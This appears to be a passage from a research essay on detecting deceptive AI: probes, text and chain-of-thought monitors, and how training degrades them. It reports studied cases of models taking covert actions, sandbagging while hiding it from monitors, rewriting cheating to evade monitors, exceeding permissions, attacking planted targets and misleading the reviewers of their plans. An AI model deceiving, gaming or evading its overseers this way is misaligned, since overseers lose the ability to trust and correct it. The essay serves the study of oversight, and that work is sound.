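Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Apollo Research's team reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, but they still considered it insufficient as a robust defence.

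Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported the largest test so far in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They trained several kinds of probe on it and tested them on agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In some episodes, the agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested.

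An agent that copies a file hasn't stated anything, so there is no lie to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore added a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer themselves and compared the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes".

Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another. The strongest text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider when the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives. On one large agent, Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe then flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor did.

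These results have several limits. The agents misbehaved because of an instruction, not a plan they had developed themselves. The researchers set each threshold on the same episodes they used for scoring, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is. The simplest probes, which are linear, fell behind on one of the three largest agents, Kimi K3, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.98 for two more complex designs. In the longer episodes, general questions produced too many false positives, so the researchers asked directly about a hidden side task, which requires some idea of what the agent might be doing.

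A small false positive rate per step adds up over an episode. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of honest 50-step episodes. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real use and that their dataset is largely artificial. In November 2026, their employer, FAR.AI, followed that dataset with *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios for training and testing probes.

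A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of deceptive episodes at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. The AUROC compares lies with all honest cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few honest cases with the highest scores. If those score about as high as a typical lie, the probe must either miss many lies or raise more false alarms.

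Probes have also struggled with models that lie because of their training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. Across 31 models, the detectors were better at catching lies induced by a prompt when the model was more capable. But every detector based on activations or on the model's answer probabilities did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues later did better with seven similar models and one of their own, all trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. However, a much simpler check, which measured how strongly the model leaned towards admitting that it had been untruthful, had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe.

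### Whether a lie requires the truth

The main argument for white-box detectors is that a model has to do extra internal work to lie. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) accept that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But they argue that lying only when it won't be caught, or inventing a plausible excuse, probably requires a strong internal representation of the truth. For example, if a user spent an hour questioning the coding assistant that rewrote its tests about its supposed repair, the assistant would have to keep track of what it really did to avoid contradicting itself. An assistant that had repaired the program would not have to keep a false account consistent with what it did.

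The Deception Team also argue that this signal is hard to remove, because training after the initial stage seldom creates entirely new representations and suppressing existing ones tends to damage a model's abilities. In the earlier payoffs, an uncaught lie earns 2 and an honest answer earns 1. If lying without the signal reduces the model's reward by C, an undetectable lie earns 2 − C, which is more than honesty earns only if C is below 1. For the malaria parasites that lost hrp2, the equivalent reduction in fitness seems to have been close to zero.

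The evidence about C for language models is thin. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals, and its report *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating for reward. The signal makes detection possible, but it may not be necessary for cheating, just as hrp2 accompanied malaria without being necessary for it.

An informal experiment suggests that this may happen. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models endorsed 41 to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% normally. Truth probes' readings of these falsehoods also shifted towards "true". But when Ghosh removed the directions in the activations that the probes relied on, the effect shrank by only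 0 to 13%, so most of it didn't depend on those directions. Playing a character is different from planning a lie, and Ghosh is unsure of the mechanism, but the result counts against assuming that a model's answers depend on whatever a probe can read.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that even a perfect lie detector would score only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

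### Frozen copies and live models

How training affects a probe depends on which model's activations the probe reads. Developers can keep a frozen copy of the original model, give it the trained policy's responses as text, and apply the probe to the copy's activations. Training doesn't change the copy, so the policy can affect the score only through the words it writes. Cundy and Gleave did this in their main experiments.

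The drawback of this protection is that the frozen copy contains nothing the policy has learned since the copy was made. Suppose two models both write "I have no hidden goal", and only one is telling the truth. If the two conversations are identical, a frozen copy will compute the same activations for both and give them the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe read the activations of the model making the denial, and in their best case it separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.997.

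A probe on a frozen copy is thus closer to a text monitor than to a test of the trained model's internals. It can still work well when the conversation contains the facts that a lie contradicts. *AgentDecept* used a different model altogether. Its probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts from Gemini, so the weak results don't show how well a probe on Gemini's own activations could work.

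A probe on the live model, the one in training, can detect what the text doesn't reveal. But training may then change the activations as well as the words. If the probe's score forms part of the reward R, the weights affect the expected reward in two ways:

gradient of expected reward = E[R · ∇ log π(y | x)] + E[∇R]

E is the average over the policy's responses. The first term changes how often the policy gives each response, and the second changes how the probe scores a response whose words stay the same.

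Ordinary reward training uses only the first term. The update rule given earlier treats R as a fixed number and doesn't calculate how the weights affect the probe's output. All eight responses in a group also come from the same weights, so the reward can't favour one representation of the same sentence over another. The representation can still drift as the weights change, but the update doesn't direct that drift towards evading the probe.

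Developers bring in the second term if they instead train directly on the probe's score, by including it in the quantity that gradient descent minimises. Every step then adjusts the weights to lower the score, and the signal could disappear without any change in the model's answers. Pope and Belrose found it reassuring that gradient descent can adjust every weight, but here that ability works against the detector.

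The Deception Team think probes should survive typical reward training better than text monitors do, and they give the weaker pressure on internals as a second reason. They report surprisingly little optimisation against probes in their own experiments, although some earlier work suggested otherwise. Hollinsworth and colleagues also saw little sign of drift in the retrained probes in their earlier study of model size.

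Those results concern single training runs. Across releases, developers may compare several candidate models and keep the one that a probe flags least. The candidates have different weights and may represent the same lie differently, so this choice can favour a model whose lies give the probe a weaker signal, even if no training run favoured weaker signals.

### Deception without a deceptive thought

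The argument of *Deep Deceptiveness*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, would apply even to a probe that training had not affected. Soares imagines an AI that sends orders for biology experiments to a human-run laboratory. Its training has taught it to drop any thought about getting past human review. It notices that some orders take much longer than others. The review causes the delays, but the AI can't think about that, so it treats them as an unexplained obstacle.

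The AI learned general methods for dealing with obstacles by working on harmless problems. One is to restate a problem in abstract terms, solve the abstract version and translate the solution back. It applies this method to the delays, and the resulting plan avoids review. No single step resembles the thoughts that training suppressed. A detector sensitive enough to react to the abstract version might also interfere with the AI's work on strategy games and network routing.

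Soares considers the details of the story unlikely. But if general methods can combine in this way, success with today's models is weak evidence about later ones, which will have more abstract methods. Soares sees two solutions, which are to build an AI whose objectives deception really wouldn't serve, or to understand its thinking well enough to prevent such combinations. Soares expects the second to require far more understanding than penalising visible deception does.

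Whether this defeats probes depends on what the AI represents once it has the plan. If it represents that the operators will now miss something, a follow-up question might expose it. Otherwise, the AI believes its own denial, so there is no lie for a probe to detect.

Two of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models illustrate the second possibility on a small scale. One had been trained to underperform secretly in mathematics, and the probe barely distinguished its false denials from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal. The other model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, perhaps because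 the model didn't treat the goal as its own when talking to free users. Neither model reasoned its way to deception as Soares's AI does, but in both cases the probe could detect a falsehood only if the model represented it as one.

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises a more theoretical doubt about whether full access to a model's internals would always reveal which of two processes produced a good-looking result. Its closest example is a test for prime numbers, which a number n passes if aⁿ − a is divisible by n for randomly chosen values of a. Every prime passes, but so does 561 (3 × 11 × 17), and the calculation doesn't show that 561 passes for a different reason. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560.

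Mathematicians have since found tests that tell such numbers from primes, so the example isn't a true counterexample, and ARC had no other. The post's author still gave about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to be useful. This is a worst-case question about very capable systems, so the answer is of little use for predicting how well a probe will work on current models.

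### Written reasoning

A model's chain of thought lies between its answers and its activations. On a hard problem, the model may need to write out its reasoning to succeed. The Deception Team mention recent evidence that models struggle to hide their reasoning on difficult tasks. But the chain of thought is also text that the model samples. If it samples eight responses, each contains different reasoning, and a reward can favour whichever a monitor finds least suspicious.

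Researchers at OpenAI found in March 2025 that a model penalised for showing an intent to cheat could keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

The protection also weakens as models become able to do more without writing anything down, and Hollinsworth and colleagues give this as a reason to develop probes. For now, written reasoning can still be the better source. A language model that read the chain of thought was the only detector that still performed well on Cooney and colleagues' specially trained models, averaging 82% accuracy across lies and honest answers. That figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers had also used the chain of thought to verify what those models believed.

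### When training against one detector affects another

A 2026 study of held-out monitors tested whether detectors that play no part in setting the reward remain reliable. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on short programming problems. The reward depended on a test that a program could pass without solving the problem, so the model could cheat. The reward was roughly

R = task score − λ · P

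The task score was 1 if the program passed and 0 if it didn't. P was a detector's rating, from 0 to 1, of how suspicious the response was.

Models that stayed honest throughout a run solved at most about 60% of problems. If honest attempts raise no suspicion, cheating earned more reward on average whenever 1 − λP exceeded 0.6. To make cheating unprofitable, the detector's suspicion, P, had to be above 0.4 with λ at 1, or above 0.8 with λ at 0.5.

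The study used six detectors. Four were language-model monitors, two based on a weaker model (Claude Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example cheats) and two on a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat, 0.99). For each model, one monitor read only the program and the other also read the reasoning. The remaining two detectors were linear probes on a frozen copy of the original model. One was trained on honest and dishonest solutions to the same problems, and the other on different material. In each run, one detector determined the penalty and the researchers tracked all six. Control runs had no penalty.

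The researchers measured two kinds of failure. A detector is *evaded* if its average suspicion score for cheating responses falls, so that a threshold chosen before training catches fewer of them. It is *degraded* if it becomes worse at separating cheating responses from honest ones. They measured separation by d′, the gap between the average scores for cheating and honest responses, in standard deviations.

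| Detector that set the penalty | Evasion | Effect on how well other detectors separated cheating from honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger language model | The model seldom fooled it, and mostly cheated only when the penalty was small | Most improved |
| Weaker language model | Carried over well to the other version of the same monitor | The probes degraded |
| Linear probe | Sometimes carried over to language-model monitors, with wide margins of error | All language-model monitors degraded strongly, again with wide margins |

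Most detectors also degraded slightly in the control runs, probably because the model's responses changed as it cheated more. The last column shows the effects after the researchers subtracted this decline.

The damage was severe in one run, where the weaker monitor set the penalty after reading both the program and the reasoning. The stronger monitor read the same material and had no influence on the reward, yet its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. If the scores for honest and dishonest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 1% false positives would have caught 92% of the cheating before training and 14% afterwards. The stronger monitor still gave cheating high suspicion scores, but the model's honest answers had come to resemble its dishonest ones and so scored high too. Neither probe could distinguish honest from dishonest answers at all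 after training.

Because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, changes in the text must have caused their failure. The study shows that a penalty can make a white-box detector fail without altering any representation it reads. It didn't test probes on the live model, where changes in the activations could weaken them further.

The researchers ran only a few dozen training runs, with one model and one kind of task. They advise against trusting the individual estimates, and they couldn't have predicted whether probes and language-model monitors would damage each other. They conclude more broadly that such damage sometimes happens and that developers shouldn't assume a detector is safe from it.

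### Detectors kept in reserve

A detector can therefore lose accuracy even if it never affects the reward. The earlier calculation, in which developers train against one test and reject models that fail another, depended on the second test staying as good as before. Developers need to check this by scoring responses from the trained model that are known to be honest or deceptive, and these are harder to obtain than examples from the original model.

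Developers' options depend on whether the problem is evasion or degradation. Suppose a detector has a d′ of 3.75 and a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses. If training lowers all scores by 1.5 standard deviations, the detector will catch only 47% of the cheating. Lowering the threshold by the same amount brings this back to 92%, and developers need only honest responses from the trained model to find the new threshold. If d′ has fallen to 1.25, no threshold can restore the original performance. In the study, evasion carried over between detectors more consistently than degradation did, so recalibration may often restore a reserve detector's performance.

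Detectors that degraded tended to do so gradually. A few checks during training could therefore reveal a problem that a single check at the end might miss, since the detector may no longer work by then. But developers who keep changing a run in response to a reserve detector are in effect training against it.

It is also unclear which detector to hold back. Penalties from the strongest monitor harmed the others least, which is a reason to use it in training. But when the model slightly lowered that monitor's suspicion score, the weaker monitor's score fell by at least as much. The drops were small, often from 1.0 to 0.9, so extending the pattern to a model that fools the strongest monitor completely is speculative. If the pattern holds, developers who train against their best detector will deter more cheating, but any cheating that gets past it will probably also get past the weaker detectors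 they held back.

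## What correction has done to recent large models

Developers have tried to correct deceptive behaviour in several of the largest models and published some of the results. If correction breeds subtler deceivers, uncaught deception should have grown while caught deception fell. Developers can't count uncaught deception directly, and the models also became more capable over the same period, so any drop in caught deception has several possible explanations.

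### Training against covert actions

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. The researchers didn't think either model could yet carry out a full scheme, so they counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

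OpenAI knew that punishing covert actions might only teach the models to hide them better, so it used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read written rules and reason about them before it acts. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations and to refuse tasks it can't complete within the rules. The training combined imitation of example responses with reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

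The training tasks were narrow. Each gave the model a problem and a rule to follow while solving it, as *Can you just train models not to scheme?* explains. The tests covered a much wider range of covert actions, in more than 180 environments built by different researchers using different methods. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. If those falls are genuine, the training did far more than install the "local patches" that Yudkowsky expects.

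The improvement was smaller in conversations that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, while o3's covert actions fell by 97%. OpenAI measured the two differently and warns against comparing them directly, but it doesn't fully understand why deception in these conversations didn't fall further.

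The Decoder reports that in some of the covert actions that remained, the models cited the rules correctly and broke them anyway, or misquoted them to justify deception. Misquoting the rules looks like a new behaviour, since a model can't misquote rules it has never seen. It isn't necessarily subtler, because anyone who knows the rules and reads the model's reasoning can spot it.

### Whether the models recognised the tests

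A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would also have produced these results. To find out whether suspicion affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test, and rarer when they added such remarks. Awareness of evaluation also rose during the anti-scheming training, so it could account for some of the improvement.

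If o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and its behaviour otherwise stayed the same, greater awareness could explain the whole fall in covert actions only if the share of runs in which it fails to recognise the test shrank by 97%. For example, if it recognised 10% of tests before training, it would have to recognise about 97% afterwards. If awareness rose by less than that, honesty or some other cause would have to explain the rest of the fall.

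Models' awareness of being evaluated also rises without a penalty, so the rise doesn't show that they learned to evade one. OpenAI saw it during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post that OpenAI also published, found the same in o3 and newer models across many kinds of task. One of the anti-scheming researchers says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that awareness rose even though the team had removed every example that mentioned being evaluated, so the models didn't simply copy it from the examples they imitated.

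Two further experiments tested how durable the correction was. In the first, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Anti-scheming training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In the second, they further trained a model that had already had the safety training, this time for performance alone. It became more deceptive again and referred to the rules less often. Because the correction had already stopped, this result suggests that task rewards can undo honesty even when there is no detector to evade.

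### Anthropic's accidental training on reasoning

Anthropic has a policy of not training its models against monitors that read their reasoning or activations. It disclosed in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that it had broken this policy by accident. A technical error gave the code that sets rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

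In some of these episodes the reward came from a preference model, which could have scored a response lower because of what the reasoning contained. When OpenAI deliberately applied this kind of pressure in a March 2025 experiment, its model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that there was some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

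*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and an internal miscommunication exposed it for Opus 4. Redwood argues that a developer that can't reliably keep a signal out of training can't fully trust what that signal later shows. It also warns that new models could inherit concealed reasoning if developers start their training on an affected model's chains of thought.

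Redwood thinks that an inspector who looked at 100 random reward inputs, and knew what to look for, would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, since if 8% of episodes are affected, a sample of 100 has only about one chance in 4,000 of missing them all. The earlier error would have been much harder to find, because at 0.01% the same sample has a 99% chance of containing no affected episodes.

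But Redwood doesn't think the accidents caused most of the damage. In an appendix to its post, it guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because they don't separate reasoning sharply from answers. A penalty on what a Claude model says in its answers may therefore also change what it writes in its reasoning. Shared machinery might otherwise help a penalty reduce subtle lies, but here it does harm because the penalty also removes the written evidence that a monitor relies on.

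Mythos Preview doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading the model's internals found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts where it hadn't written that suspicion down. In another test, the model had to continue work in which someone had already begun to sabotage research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an early checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its actions matched its written reasoning much less often than earlier models' actions matched theirs. Because these models differ in ability, the comparison doesn't show that correction made the sabotage subtler. Showing that would require the mismatch to grow between two checkpoints of one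 model.

### How Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding concealment

After early internal users saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise such behaviour. These tasks reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the job, because a reward for finishing could have encouraged more covert versions of it.

By the earlier reasoning about payoffs, this training should do little to reinforce hidden violations, because an uncaught one earns no more reward than good behaviour. The protection is incomplete because the same model also trains on many other tasks that do reward success. Some of the new tasks begin after the misbehaviour has happened, so that the model learns to admit it and avoid making things worse.

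Anthropic also separates what it trains on from what it uses to look for problems. When a monitor or audit finds a subtle problem, the company builds a simple test that recreates it, tries fixes against that test, and trains on a third set of situations. It doesn't train against the original monitor, although the monitor's findings influence what the company decides to fix.

In a stress test, Anthropic took examples of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still treated every kind of cheating as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of them below the threshold for severe. The model's weights did not change, so rewriting, feedback and selecting the best versions were enough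 to produce evasion.

### Better behaviour and less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports both fewer violations and weaker monitoring in the same model. It compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 simulated coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's own work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

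The monitor relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. The flags alone therefore can't rule out that Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught a little less than half as large a share of Astra's violations as of Sol's.

Tests that score actions provide better evidence of an improvement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | None |
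| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | None |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training finished. It designed the third after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Astra's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, but OpenAI didn't build training tasks to target this test. The result therefore suggests that penalising some kinds of violation reduced other kinds.

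Correction didn't reduce every kind of misbehaviour. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Awareness of testing also makes the results harder to interpret. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs in one scenario, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and Apollo doesn't consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

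Monitors that read only the chain of thought have become less useful. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to follow an arbitrary constraint in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains of about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and Sol in 16.1%. When OpenAI told them to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's.

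Astra wasn't better at every kind of hiding. In one test, the models had to smuggle out confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, which made it easier to catch from its actions alone. In the test with planted targets, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack that Astra had been instructed to make. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

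OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning. Redwood Research had earlier credited the company with apparently keeping such pressure out of its training. A penalty on the reasoning itself therefore probably did not cause the decline, although penalties on actions could have affected the reasoning indirectly.

### Correcting ten failures automatically

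*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by Anthropic and university researchers, offers more encouraging evidence. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. They trained models of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes per method.

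For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on another and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. Using the geometric mean makes learning the peculiarities of a single test much less rewarding.

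The researchers then tested the methods on one benchmark per failure that was not used in training and that the operating system kept hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. For further testing, the researchers picked the leading candidate with the best score on the hidden benchmark for each failure. They tested these methods with Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns. Petri had not influenced any of the earlier choices. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

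The variety of benchmarks seems to have been important, since the result didn't generalise when the agents optimised a single one. The methods the study highlights also mostly trained models towards better answers, through imitation or preferred pairs, instead of penalising whatever a detector caught. That resembles the fixed-pair training in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, which produced less deception than on-policy training.

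A monitor confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In eight of those, the agent had also tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans, but none of the eight methods ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The monitor may have missed other cheating. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to evade the monitor.

In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on this data raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Petri was the target of the training this time, so it was no longer an independent check.

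The study is good evidence that correction can reduce deception beyond the tests used to guide it. It is weaker evidence about subtlety, because the researchers measured how often models misbehaved, not how hard the remaining cases were to catch. They also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which partly erased similar gains in the OpenAI and Apollo study.

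### Four explanations for a decline in detectability

Penalties may have selected for deception that escapes the detector. OpenAI's March 2025 experiment and the study of held-out monitors show that this can happen, but in both cases researchers applied the penalty deliberately. For Mythos Preview, exposure of its reasoning could have had the same effect. For Astra, only penalties on actions or answers could have had it, unless OpenAI's account of how it trained Astra is wrong.

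Greater capability explains much of what changed in Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that, without writing any reasoning, Astra has a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems before. A model that needs to write down less of its reasoning can hide more of it, whether or not anyone has penalised the model. OpenAI found that control over the chain of thought rose along with this ability and increased during reinforcement learning. That stage both rewards success and penalises misbehaviour, so the timing doesn't show which caused the increase.

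A change in reasoning style could also make a model harder to monitor without making it more deceptive. Most of the gap between Astra and Sol came from Astra's shorter chains of thought. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length, though in two kinds of test it persisted even in long chains. Astra also tended to describe a forbidden workaround in milder terms, as ordinary code tidying. Forkast, a trade outlet, attributes less legible reasoning to a design called recurrent depth. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain a related but separate change, Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

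Finally, better tests may find deception that older ones missed. OpenAI now tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6, so figures from successive reports can differ even if the models don't. Changes in testing can't explain the gap in monitorability between Sol and Astra, because OpenAI ran the same tests on both. They are a more serious problem when comparing reports from different years or companies.

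### A comparison that could separate them

Sol and Astra differ in their data, training and ability, so no comparison between them can isolate the effect of a penalty. Developers could instead take one checkpoint and train two copies on the same tasks, for the same number of steps, with a deception penalty in only one. They would then judge both copies by a measure that had never affected the reward. The explanations predict different results:

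| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Selection by penalties | Deception becomes harder to catch in the penalised copy than in the other |
| Greater capability | It becomes harder to catch in both copies, by about the same amount |
| Changed reasoning style | The difference shrinks when reasoning of equal length is compared |
| Better tests | The original checkpoint also looks worse when developers rerun it on the new tests |

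More than one of these explanations could be true, and a penalty might change reasoning style. Developers would also need to count the missed cases, since a lower catch rate could come from filtering alone. Planted targets help because the computer's logs record whether the model attacked them, regardless of what it wrote. The study of held-out monitors included runs without a penalty, but only for one small model on short programming problems.

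At the rates seen in ordinary work, the comparison would need many tasks. Suppose the penalised copy produced 15 missed violations in 54,218 tasks and the other copy 10. The difference of 5 is no larger than its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Reaching two standard errors would take about 217,000 tasks per copy, or tests that provoke violations more often. The training would also have to be repeated, because two runs with identical settings can differ by chance.

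Counting violations also doesn't show what either copy would do if it expected to escape detection. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a possible test. A model that seeks a grader's approval and one that shares its developers' aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Apollo therefore trains the model on invented documents that make it believe the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want, then records whether it follows the grader or them. If developers ran this test on both copies and the penalised one followed the grader more often, the penalty would have made it more reward-seeking, even if it lied less in every ordinary test.
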